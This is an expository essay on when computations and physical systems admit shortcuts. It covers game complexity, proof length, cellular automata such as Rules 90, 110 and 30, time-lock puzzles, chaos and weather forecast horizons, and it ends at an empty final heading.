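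To show that no method is fundamentally faster, we need a way to turn any exponentially long computation into a game. Suppose Alice claims that a program printed "yes" after t steps, and Bob doubts it. The contents of a memory cell after a step depend only on what that cell and its neighbours held just before. So Alice must state what those few cells held at step t − 1. Bob challenges one of these statements, Alice backs it up with statements about step t − 2, and they continue until they reach the program's input, which both can see. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one of the statements she gives to support it must also be false, so Bob can challenge a false statement in every round until he can check one against the input. If her claim is true, she can win by telling the truth.

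The players only have to track a step number, a cell number and a few symbols, and even a huge step number takes few digits to write. A small game position can therefore represent one moment in a dispute about a huge computation, provided the game can last for an exponential number of moves.

In 1979 Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra showed that certain games about logical formulas are hard enough to represent any such dispute. In one game, each player has a set of true-or-false variables and must flip one every turn, and the first player whose formula becomes true loses. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein (1981) constructed chess positions that force the players to play this game with their pieces, and J. M. Robson did the same for Go in 1983 with a related formula game. Demaine, Shen and Wu (2014) review these translations in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* and note that the resulting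 bound doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems need exponential time, and we can translate instances of these problems into positions on boards of polynomial size. So any algorithm that plays perfectly from every position must, in the worst case, take time exponential in some fixed power of n.

The result depends on the rules. Tournament chess lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. If a rule like this keeps the length of play polynomial in n, the problem is in PSPACE, and then it is hard only if P and PSPACE differ. Robson's proof uses Japanese Go rules, which forbid only the immediate repetition of a position. Many other rule sets forbid repeating any earlier position, and Demaine and colleagues listed the exact complexity of Go under that rule as an open problem.

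### What this leaves open about the 8-by-8 board

These theorems don't apply to ordinary chess, because its board has a fixed size. There are at most 13^64, or about 2 × 10^71, ways to fill the 8-by-8 board. That is far too many to list, but it means that some finite table contains the right move for every position. Nobody has proved that a short program couldn't find those moves too. The theorem for chess on larger boards covers arbitrary positions, including ones that are designed to encode a logic problem and would never come up in a real game, so it doesn't show that the opening position is hard to evaluate, even on very large boards.

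The simple game of Nim can have even more possibilities than chess, yet it has an easy winning strategy. Fraenkel therefore rejects the common explanation that chess is difficult because of its huge number of possible games. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player can tell who is winning by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another. The player to move loses under perfect play exactly when every column has an even number of 1s. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) have two 1s in each column, so the player to move loses.

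A rule as simple as this can't exist for chess on boards of every size, since it would decide every position quickly. One might still exist for the 8-by-8 board. I doubt it, but the complexity results aren't evidence either way.

### Searching for a proof

In a 1956 letter, Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of length n. Trying every possible string of symbols takes time that grows exponentially with n. Gödel wrote that if the time needed grew only like n or n², a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

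Gödel's problem is now a standard example of an NP-complete problem, provided that n is written as a row of n marks, so that the input is at least as long as the proof. A machine can check a proof line by line, so the proof itself serves as the certificate. Finding short proofs is therefore hard in general only if P and NP differ. Fischer and Rabin showed, without any such assumption, that some true sentences have no short proof.

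The axioms can also affect how long a proof has to be. Pakhomov and Daoud compared two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic that prove exactly the same statements. The first includes induction, the principle that if something is true of 0, and is true of x + 1 whenever it is true of x, then it is true of every number. The second replaces induction with a separate axiom for each prime p, which states that dividing any number by p leaves a remainder from 0 to p − 1. They considered the statement that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive number up to 2^(2^n). With induction, the length of the proof is only polynomial in n. Without induction, the proof must use an axiom for a prime above half of 2^(2^n), and that axiom is longer than the prime itself. For n = 6, the proof has more than 9 × 10^18 symbols.

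Gödel had found a more extreme effect in 1936 for systems that include multiplication. If a system U can't prove some statement A, then adding A as an axiom shortens the proofs of some theorems that U could already prove, by so much that no computable function limits the saving. One way to see this is through statements of the form "A or B", which all have very short proofs once A is an axiom. If the savings had a computable limit, we could find out whether U alone proves "A or B" by checking every proof up to a known length. This would tell us whether B follows from U together with "not A", and no algorithm can answer that for every B in a consistent system that contains ordinary arithmetic.

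A new axiom or a better concept can make an impractically long proof short. But Fischer and Rabin's bound shows that no easily recognised set of axioms makes every proof in Presburger arithmetic short.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, which he steered, drawing on years of preparation. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, the proof is 17 million lines of code, and two independent groups announced the day after it was published that they had full confidence in it.

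This doesn't conflict with any of the lower bounds. They apply to methods that must give the right answer for every statement of a certain kind, and they guarantee only that some of those statements are hard. No such theorem showed that the Riemann hypothesis was one of the hard ones. For any single yes-or-no question, some trivial program prints the right answer, so the number of steps needed to answer it doesn't measure the question's difficulty. The length of the shortest proof is a meaningful measure, but nobody had shown that the shortest proof for the Riemann hypothesis had to be too long to write down. People had failed to find a proof for 167 years, which was evidence that the problem was hard for people but didn't establish a lower bound.

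Mathematicians also choose problems that connect to theories they already have, rather than picking at random from all the sentences of a given length. Those theories supply concepts that can shorten a proof. Alpöge and Claude can't have relied on blind search either, because even with only two options for each line, there would be 2^17,000,000 possible proofs of 17 million lines.

Alpöge and Claude found a proof of a single statement, and Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing the search took. Gödel's machine would have to be guaranteed to find a proof, in polynomial time, of every statement that has one of manageable length. So their proof doesn't show that such a machine is possible, or that P equals NP.

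## When is there no shortcut to the future state of a simulation?

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some programs have no large shortcut, but it rarely helps determine whether a particular program has one. A simulation is an especially simple kind of program that starts from a complete description of a system and repeatedly applies one fixed rule. Researchers have studied shortcuts most closely in cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at once, each according to the states of the cells around it.

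### Two rules side by side

In the simplest cellular automata, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each arrangement, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, surveyed these rules in the 1980s and numbered them from 0 to 255.

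Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise (the exclusive-or of the neighbours). *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes Rule 110 as changing a 0 to a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 to a 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Here are the first steps of each, starting from a single 1.

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
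| 0 | `000010000` | `000010000` |
| 1 | `000101000` | `000110000` |
| 2 | `001000100` | `001110000` |
| 3 | `010101010` | `011010000` |
| 4 | `100000001` | `111110000` |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. After two steps, a cell's state is the exclusive-or of the starting states of the cells two places to its left and right, because the cell's own starting state enters twice and cancels out. Repeating the argument with doubled distances shows that after 2^k steps, a cell's state is the exclusive-or of the starting states of the two cells 2^k places away.

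For any other number of steps, we can combine jumps. A million is the sum of seven powers of 2, so seven jumps are enough, and a cell's state after a million steps is the exclusive-or of 2^7 = 128 starting cells. Simulating every step would take about a trillion cell updates, because the number of cells that can affect the answer grows with each step back.

The shortcut works because the effects of different starting cells simply add up. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (Goles, Meunier and colleagues, 2009) describes another consequence of this. Suppose Alice knows only the left half of the starting row and Bob only the right half. Under Rule 90, each can work out a cell's final state as if the other's half were all 0s. Alice then sends Bob her one-bit result, and he combines it with his own to get the answer. This method fails for Rule 110, where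 the effect of changing one cell depends on the states of its neighbours.

### How Rule 110 computes

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. His former assistant Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Under Rule 110, small disturbances called gliders travel at fixed speeds through a regular background, and some collisions change the gliders or produce new ones. Cook arranged the gliders so that their collisions carry out the steps of a very simple computer, which he called a cyclic tag system.

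A cyclic tag system has a string of 0s and 1s and a circular list of words. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string, adds the current word to the end if the deleted symbol was 1, and moves on to the next word. Woods and Neary (2006), in *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines*, give the example of the list 00, 010, 11 with the starting string 011:

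1. The first symbol is 0, so the system only deletes it, leaving 11.
2. The first symbol is 1, so the system deletes it and adds the second word, 010, giving 1010.
3. The first symbol is 1 again, so the system deletes it and adds 11, giving 01011.
4. The first symbol is 0, which leaves 1011.

With a suitable list, such a system can imitate any Turing machine. In Rule 110, gliders in the middle of the row represent the string, and a repeating pattern to the right represents the list of words. A repeating pattern to the left sends in gliders that turn newly added symbols into a form the system can read. In Cook's later version, a particular 14-bit string eventually appears if and only if the Turing machine halts.

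This wasn't enough to show that Rule 110 is hard to predict over a given number of steps, as Theyssier (2021) points out in *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata*. Cook's translation was exponentially slow, so a million steps of Rule 110 might have carried out only a handful of steps of useful computation. Neary and Woods (2006) removed this slowdown in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*. They showed that a cyclic tag system can imitate t steps of a Turing machine in about t³ log t steps, and that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete.

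### Building a logic circuit out of cells

Many P-completeness proofs build a logic circuit into the starting pattern, so that the circuit's output appears as the later state of one chosen cell. The construction is easiest to follow in a three-dimensional automaton that Moore analysed in *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness*. Each cell takes a majority vote among itself and its six nearest neighbours, so it becomes 1 when at least four of those seven cells are 1.

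A wire is a long channel with a floor and two walls made of 1s. Each cell inside the channel starts as 0 and touches three 1s, one short of a majority. If the cell at one end becomes 1, the next cell touches four 1s and becomes 1 too, so the signal travels along the channel cell by cell. The walls and floor stay 1 because each of their cells already has a majority of 1s.

A gate is a place where three channels meet at a central cell. If that cell touches two permanent 1s, it switches on only after signals arrive along two channels, which makes an AND gate. If it touches three permanent 1s, one signal is enough, which makes an OR gate. The signals don't have to arrive together, because a cell inside a wire stays on once it has switched on. The automaton has no NOT gate and doesn't need one, because "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)". We can therefore push every "not" back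 through the circuit until it applies only to the inputs, and set those inputs accordingly.

Anyone who could predict this automaton quickly could therefore evaluate any circuit quickly. Moore used a similar construction for the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each site of a lattice has a spin that points up or down. At zero temperature, the model updates one randomly chosen site at a time. The spin there takes the direction of most of its neighbours, or a random direction if they are evenly split. In three or more dimensions, deciding whether a given spin has any chance of pointing up after t steps is P-complete.

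In one dimension both problems are easy. Moore left the two-dimensional case open but suspected that it might have a fast parallel method. Wires on a flat surface can't cross, and fast parallel methods already exist for AND-OR circuits without crossing wires.

### What P-completeness rules out

If we give every cell its own processor, we can simulate t steps of an automaton in about t successive steps. A drastic parallel shortcut would take only some fixed power of log t steps. When t is a trillion, (log t)² is about 1,600. A P-complete prediction task has such a shortcut only if P equals NC, which most theorists doubt.

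P-completeness gives no lower bound on the total amount of work. Simulating t steps of Rule 110 directly takes about t² cell updates, but its P-completeness doesn't rule out a method that needs only t^1.5 operations, or a more modest parallel shortcut that takes √t successive steps. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis about machine learning also relies on this distinction between total work and successive steps.

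Moore and Nordahl's *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves a sharper limit for lattice gases, which are automata that imitate fluids. In the simplest one, particles move along the lines of a square grid, and two that collide head-on leave at right angles to their original paths. A particle's presence or absence can represent a bit, and collisions can act as gates. A circuit with n gates becomes a lattice gas that runs for about n steps.

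Anne Condon had already studied square circuits, which are as wide as they are deep, so n gates form √n layers. She showed that if parallel computers could always evaluate such circuits in substantially fewer than √n successive steps, they could speed up every problem in P by some power of its running time. Moore and Nordahl's translation extends this result to the gas. Unless every problem in P allows such a speed-up, no parallel method can predict t steps of the gas in t^a successive steps with a below 1/2. For a trillion steps of the gas, this limit is roughly a million successive steps, ignoring constant factors. Moore and Nordahl conjecture that the number of successive steps needed is actually proportional to t, in which case no parallel method would be substantially faster than giving every cell a processor.

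All of these results concern the worst case, and typical starting states can be much easier to predict. One example is Langton's ant, a marker that walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns one way on white squares and the other way on black ones, and flips the colour of each square it visits. On an all-white grid, it wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps, then repeats the same 104 steps forever, moving away in a straight line. From then on, predicting its position takes one division. Yet deciding whether the ant visits a given square before a given time is P-complete, and *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (Maldonado, Gajardo and colleagues, 2017) extends this result to a large family of similar walkers. The hard cases are grids whose starting colours are arranged to form a circuit for the ant to walk through.

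For some automata, the time hierarchy theorem sets a minimum on the total work needed for prediction, without any unproven assumption. An automaton can imitate a universal Turing machine step for step, with one cell for each square of the tape and extra states to mark the machine's position. If we describe the starting row briefly and write the number of steps, t, in ordinary digits, predicting this automaton is as hard as the time-limited halting problem. The shortcut for Rule 90 starting from a single 1 takes time polynomial in the number of digits of t, but no algorithm can always predict this automaton that quickly.

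### Universal automata can be easy to predict

Some automata capable of universal computation are still easy to predict. Theyssier's examples are "freezing" automata, in which the states are ordered and a cell can only move down the order. A cell with five possible states can change at most four times, so a list of the times at which it changed is a complete and very short history. In one dimension, a program can check a prediction by moving along the row and comparing each cell's history with its neighbours', which takes very little memory. Problems of this kind are in NC, so every one-dimensional freezing automaton has a drastic parallel shortcut.

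Some freezing automata are nevertheless universal, so deciding whether a given cell will ever reach a given state is as hard as the halting problem. But the computation can't reuse old cells freely and must keep moving to fresh ones, which slows it enough that a parallel predictor can overtake it.

Predicting t steps can also be harder than predicting the long-term outcome. Theyssier describes an automaton that runs a P-complete automaton inside closed zones, each of which shrinks by one cell whenever a marker reaches its edge. Predicting t steps is P-complete, but the long-term outcome is easy to determine because every finite zone eventually disappears.

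People also can't judge how hard a rule is to predict from how simple it looks. Formenti, Goles and colleagues (2026) studied eight rules in *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction*. The rules run on a grid where cells update based on their horizontal and vertical neighbours in alternation, and stay on once they are on. Six of the rules are trivial to predict in parallel, the difficulty of one is unknown, and the last, a majority vote among three cells, has a fast parallel method. Adding a fourth cell to the vote makes prediction P-complete.

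### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram proposed a broader principle in 1985 and developed it in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. He called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all n steps. He conjectured that most processes with complex behaviour are irreducible, including many in nature. He argued in the book that, because Rule 110 is universal, the threshold for such behaviour seems "remarkably easy to reach".

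Taken literally, the definition is too easy to get around. A program that simulates Rule 110 with all the 0s and 1s swapped, and swaps them back at the end, never goes through the automaton's own states, but nobody would call it a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, set out to define how far a program may depart from the original sequence of states before it counts as a shortcut.

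Let T(n) be the time that the best step-by-step simulation takes to produce the first n states. Zwirn and Delahaye say that a program approximates the simulation if data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on appear in its memory in that order, and one fixed converter can turn each rᵢ into the automaton's i-th state. The conversion must take much less time than T(n)/n, the simulation's average time per step. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that correctly computes its n-th state, for every n, approximates the simulation.

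They then proved that no program can predict an irreducible automaton faster than the best simulation, apart from a constant factor. Suppose a program M computes the n-th state. By the definition of irreducibility, M produces the data r₁, r₂ and so on along the way. We can modify M to run the converter on each of these as it appears, so that it writes out every state in turn. The n conversions together take much less time than T(n), so the modified program is hardly slower than M. But it is now a step-by-step simulation, so it can't be faster than the best one, and M can be faster by at most a constant factor.

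The theorem applies only to automata that satisfy the definition, and nobody has shown that any do. Zwirn (2023) writes in *Explaining Emergence* that whether computationally irreducible functions exist is an open mathematical problem. Wolfram's principle is therefore a conjecture even for Rule 110.

Zwirn and Delahaye's list of candidates shows how easy it is to overlook a shortcut. Besides Rules 30 and 110, they named 2ⁿ in decimal notation, n! (the product of all whole numbers up to n) and the n-th prime number. All three have shortcuts. Squaring 2^50 gives 2^100 without any of the 49 powers in between. A program can compute n! by multiplying the numbers in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, without producing the smaller factorials. It can also find the n-th prime without listing the earlier ones, because there are ways to count the primes up to x in about x^(2/3)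 steps. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Zwirn accepted that a program can compute 3ⁿ without computing every smaller power.

Rule 30 is Wolfram's favourite candidate. A cell becomes the exclusive-or of its left neighbour and "itself or its right neighbour". If the row starts with a single 1, the column of states below that cell looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, wrote that he had wondered about this column for more than 35 years. He offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions, which Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* lists:

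- Does the column never settle into a repeating pattern?
- Do 0s and 1s appear equally often on average?
- Does computing the n-th cell of the column take at least about n steps?

No solution to any of these problems appears to have been announced. The third is whether finding the n-th cell takes at least on the order of n steps. A proof that it does would also settle the first problem, because if the column eventually repeated, dividing n by the length of the repeating block would be enough to find the n-th cell. Even with such a proof, Rule 30 might not be irreducible, because simulating it takes about n² updates and the proof would establish only a lower bound of n.

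### Predicting less than the full state

A process with no shortcut to its exact state may still have a shortcut to some of its large-scale features. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) tested this on all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of two, three or four cells and looked for ways to replace each block with a single coarse cell, discarding some of the detail. A replacement succeeded if the coarse cells followed a fixed rule of their own, so that running the original automaton and then discarding detail gave the same result as discarding detail first and then running the coarse rule.

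Rule 146 is an example. Under this rule, a cell is 1 at the next step if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. We divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all its cells are 1. A block is full exactly when it and the block on each side were full three steps earlier. So after 3t steps, a block is full exactly when it and the t blocks on each side were full at the start. We can check this from the starting row without simulating any steps, but it doesn't give us the arrangement of 0s and 1s in the other blocks.

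Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 automata, including Rule 110. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with 0 and 1 swapped. They couldn't tell whether no coarse rule exists for these 16 or whether the blocks they searched were too small.

This is good evidence that some features of a universal automaton's future can be predicted with little computation. It is weaker evidence that the interesting features can be, because a coarse prediction may contain almost no information. For example, under Rule 110 no row can turn into one containing 01010, so predicting that 01010 will be absent from every future row is correct but nearly useless. Moore and Nordahl give a more encouraging example. Their automaton of colliding billiard balls is universal, but its average behaviour on a large scale follows the heat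 equation, which is easy to solve.

### Skipping ahead on regular patterns

Exact predictions can also skip steps if the same local patterns keep recurring. For any of the 256 rules, even Rule 30, a stretch of 30 cells determines its middle 10 cells after 10 steps. A program could store the answer for each of the 2^30 (about a billion) possible stretches and advance the whole row 10 steps at a time. To advance 20 steps at a time, it would need a table with 2^60 entries, or about 10^18. Such tables save only a modest amount of computation because their size grows exponentially with the number of steps skipped.

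Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm, published in 1984, avoids this by storing only the patterns that actually occur. Gosper designed it for Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which an empty cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Hashlife divides the grid into squares, then repeatedly divides each square into four until the smallest contain only a few cells. Once it has computed the future of a square's centre, it stores the result and reuses it wherever and whenever an identical square appears. It combines the stored results for small squares into results for squares twice as wide, and each doubling of the width doubles the number of steps it can skip.

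The glider gun sends out an identical moving shape every 30 steps, so Hashlife has already processed almost every square it encounters in the pattern. It can advance such patterns by trillions of steps in a short time. In an irregular pattern, few squares recur, so the table fills with results that the program never reuses, and Hashlife can be slower than ordinary simulation. The rule is the same in both cases, so whether a shortcut exists can depend on the starting pattern as much as on the rule.

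### Puzzles built to have no shortcut

Cryptographers sometimes want a computation that takes a long time no matter how many processors work on it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one in 1996 to send a message into the future. In their time-lock puzzle, the solver finds the key to an encrypted message by doing a long series of squarings. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps only the remainder after division by a large number n, and repeats this t times. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors can help only within a single squaring.

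The person who sets the puzzle has a shortcut, because they made n by multiplying two secret primes, p and q. The squarings give the remainder of 2^(2^t) when divided by n, and the remainders of powers of 2 repeat in a cycle whose length divides (p − 1)(q − 1). The setter can therefore replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). If n = 7 × 11 = 77, for example, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 6 × 10 = 60. Ten squarings give 2^1024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Doing the squarings one at a time gives the same answer, after passing through 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4.

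Nobody has proved that solvers who don't know the primes must do all t squarings. Anyone who can factor n can use the setter's shortcut, so a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm on n would solve the puzzle early. There could also be a shortcut that doesn't involve factoring, though none is known.

In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, called LCS35, to mark the 35th anniversary of the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It used a 616-digit number n and about 80 trillion squarings, and he intended it to take about 35 years to solve. With the secret primes, he could compute the answer in a few thousand multiplications.

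Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running one core of an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. A second team was then within weeks of finishing. Their computation took about two months in total because they used a reprogrammable chip configured for fast squaring. As far as anyone knows, both computed every squaring.

Rivest had underestimated how much faster computers would get at squaring. He assumed that a computer could do about 3,000 squarings per second in 1999, and that this would rise 13-fold by 2012 and another fivefold by 2034, to about 195,000. Fabrot's computer averaged about 720,000. Rivest's forecast relied mainly on faster clock speeds. These rose less than he expected, but processors did much more arithmetic in each cycle, and programmers wrote better software for multiplying large numbers.

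The 35-year estimate was also based on a solver who would start in 1999 and move to a faster computer every year. Fabrot lost little by starting in 2015, because his faster computer could do the work of those first 16 years in a small part of the time.

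## Does the same hold for predicting the physical world?

Anyone who simulates a cellular automaton knows the starting row exactly, so computation is the only obstacle. The starting state of a physical system has to be measured, and every measurement has some error. Physical predictions can therefore be limited by missing information as well as by computation. People often treat these limits as the same, but better measurements reduce the first and more computing power reduces the second.

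### Chaos without hard computation, and the reverse

One simple chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole part, and repeats. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.10110010 becomes 0.0110010, then 0.110010. Any error in the starting number also doubles at every step, so someone who knows only the first eight digits knows nothing about the number's position after eight steps. The calculation is still trivial for anyone who has enough digits, because the leading digit after a million steps is digit 1,000,001 of the starting number.

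Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, altered a rule of this kind so that it also computes. The new rule can rewrite a few digits near the point before shifting the whole string, and those digits also determine the direction and distance of the shift. A Turing machine works in the same way, with the digits as its tape. So for some of these rules, no algorithm can always determine whether the number will ever enter a given range, even if the starting number is a simple fraction known exactly. Under many of these rules, nearby starting points separate more slowly than exponentially, so this unpredictability doesn't depend on ordinary chaos.

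Moore also described a physical version, in which a single particle bounces among a finite set of curved mirrors. The particle's position each time it crosses a certain plane represents the tape, with half of the tape's digits in each coordinate. The mirrors stretch or squeeze the gaps between neighbouring paths, which shifts the digits.

The weakness is that an unlimited tape needs a position with unlimited precision, which Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes as unrealistic. If the plane is one metre across and someone can place the particle to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, each coordinate holds only about 33 binary digits. The two coordinates together would give the computer a tape of about 66 cells.

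### Particles and differential equations

Forecasters usually want to know what will happen by a definite time, not over all time. Reif and Tate (1993), in *The Complexity of N-body Simulation*, studied n charged particles that repel one another with an inverse-square force. They proved that deciding whether a chosen particle will reach a given region is PSPACE-hard, meaning that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it.

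Their proof starts with a particle that bounces among fixed obstacles, a system that can simulate any Turing machine with polynomial memory. They replaced each obstacle with a charged plate, which turns the particle back at almost the same angle if it approaches near the plate's centre. Then they replaced each plate with a small group of moving particles whose average force is almost the same as the plate's. Therefore, no formula for the particles' positions can be computed in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE.

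In the hard cases, the number of digits needed to specify the starting positions and speeds grows as a power of n. Reif and Tate also cautioned that real particles show quantum effects at such small scales, so the simple force law the proof relies on no longer holds.

A single changing quantity can be just as hard to compute. A differential equation such as h′(t) = g(t, h(t)) gives a quantity's rate of change from the time and the quantity's current value. In *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, Kawamura (2010) considered equations where g is easy to compute and changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in h. Finding h to n digits can still be PSPACE-complete, even for times between 0 and 1. Unless P equals PSPACE, some of these equations have solutions that cannot be computed in polynomial time.

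The difficulty grows with the number of digits of accuracy required, which limits its practical importance. The simplest way to solve such an equation is to take small time steps. Halving the step roughly halves the error, so each extra binary digit of accuracy doubles the work. Ten binary digits may take about a thousand steps, while a hundred may take about 10^30. Kawamura's theorem makes it unlikely that any method avoids such rapid growth for every equation, but engineers rarely need a hundred binary digits.

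### Fluids that compute

In the mid-2010s the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that a fluid might be able to compute, and that someone might then program it to concentrate its energy without limit. Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas applied the idea to frictionless fluids, which obey the Euler equations. They constructed a steady three-dimensional flow in which the path of a floating object imitates a Turing machine. In Miranda's example, described in Quanta Magazine, the object is a rubber duck that reaches a certain region if and only if the program halts, so no algorithm can always predict where the duck will go.

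This flow exists in a curved space whose geometry the mathematicians chose for the purpose. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas extended the result to flows that change over time in *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021), but the space they used may have as many as 10^35 dimensions. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a steady flow that computes in ordinary three-dimensional space. Its construction starts from a planar flow that tolerates disturbances only if they fade quickly enough with distance.

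Friction doesn't rule out such flows. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) found steady computing flows that satisfy the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe viscous fluids. The viscosity term is exactly zero for these flows, so the same flow satisfies the equations at any viscosity. They too had to reshape the space, generally by a large amount.

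### What noise changes

The main objection to these constructions is that real systems are noisy. In Moore's system, a disturbance the size of an atom would scramble every digit beyond about the 33rd. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) analyzed how noise affects prediction, using a model in which the system follows its rule for one step and then jumps to a random point within a small distance ε of where the rule put it.

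For some simple systems without noise, no algorithm can compute the share of time the system spends in each region over the long run. If we add noise of size ε, an algorithm can compute these shares for almost every value of ε. Roughly speaking, the noise blurs together states that are closer than ε, so we can divide the space into finitely many small cells and list the probability of moving from each cell to every other. We can then calculate the long-run shares from these probabilities with ordinary arithmetic. If the noisy system settles into the same shares wherever it starts, and its rule is easy to compute, then calculating the shares to within an error of α takes time polynomial in 1/α.

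Noise therefore makes long-run averages computable but the exact path harder to predict. Braverman and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a fairly accurate temperature range for a date next year.

The noisy system also keeps some computing power, equivalent to a machine with a memory of about log(1/ε) bits, up to a polynomial. This is very little memory for one particle, but a large object can have many parts that each store a bit reliably. A laptop, for example, is a noisy physical system whose circuits are designed to correct small disturbances before they accumulate. Predicting what will be on its screen in an hour can require predicting what its program will do, and the time hierarchy theorem applies to that task. So the hardness of predicting programs extends at least to the parts of the physical world that can store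 and process information reliably.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose that the starting error in a forecast of a chaotic system is ε and doubles every τ days. After t days it is ε × 2^(t/τ). If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, the horizon is

t = τ × log₂(Δ/ε).

Each tenfold improvement in the measurement's precision adds τ × log₂10, or about 3.3 doubling times, to the horizon. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return on reducing the initial uncertainty.

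Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated a horizon for a ball that bounces without friction among three round disks. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least L = 5 cm wide. Suppose we follow two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart:

1. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface directions differ by an angle of at least d/R.
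2. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, so their new directions differ by twice that, or at least 2d/R.
3. By the time they have travelled 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold per bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom has become 2.4 cm. This is larger than the radius of a disk, and we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. At exactly fivefold growth, these are the horizons for different starting errors:

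| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 11.9 |

Ten times more precision lets us predict about 1.4 more bounces. Below the scale of an atom, quantum mechanics prevents further progress, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

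The computation, by contrast, is easy. If we knew the exact starting position, we could follow the ball for a thousand bounces by carrying about 700 extra decimal digits through some simple geometry, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly. But if we know the position only to within an atom's width, we don't have those extra digits, and computing can't supply them, though new measurements can. Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* pointed out that a player who keeps watching the ball and nudging it needs only a short forecast each time.

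### Why weather may have a fixed limit

When errors grow at a steady exponential rate, better measurements always let us predict further ahead, if only slightly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might be harder to predict than this, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a small eddy spreads to eddies twice as large, then to ones twice as large again, until it reaches whole weather systems.

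A simplified version of the calculation uses a common model of turbulence, in which each stage takes about 63% as long as the one after it. If the last stage takes five days, the one before it takes about 3.1 days, the one before that about 2, and so on. Even infinitely many stages add up to only about 13.5 days. Measuring ever smaller eddies would therefore extend the forecast by less and less, and never past two weeks.

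The two-week figure predates this argument and is less certain than often assumed. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early atmospheric model. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model lacked processes that matter in the real atmosphere. More realistic simulations give somewhat longer limits. In one set, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

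### A shortcut past conventional simulation

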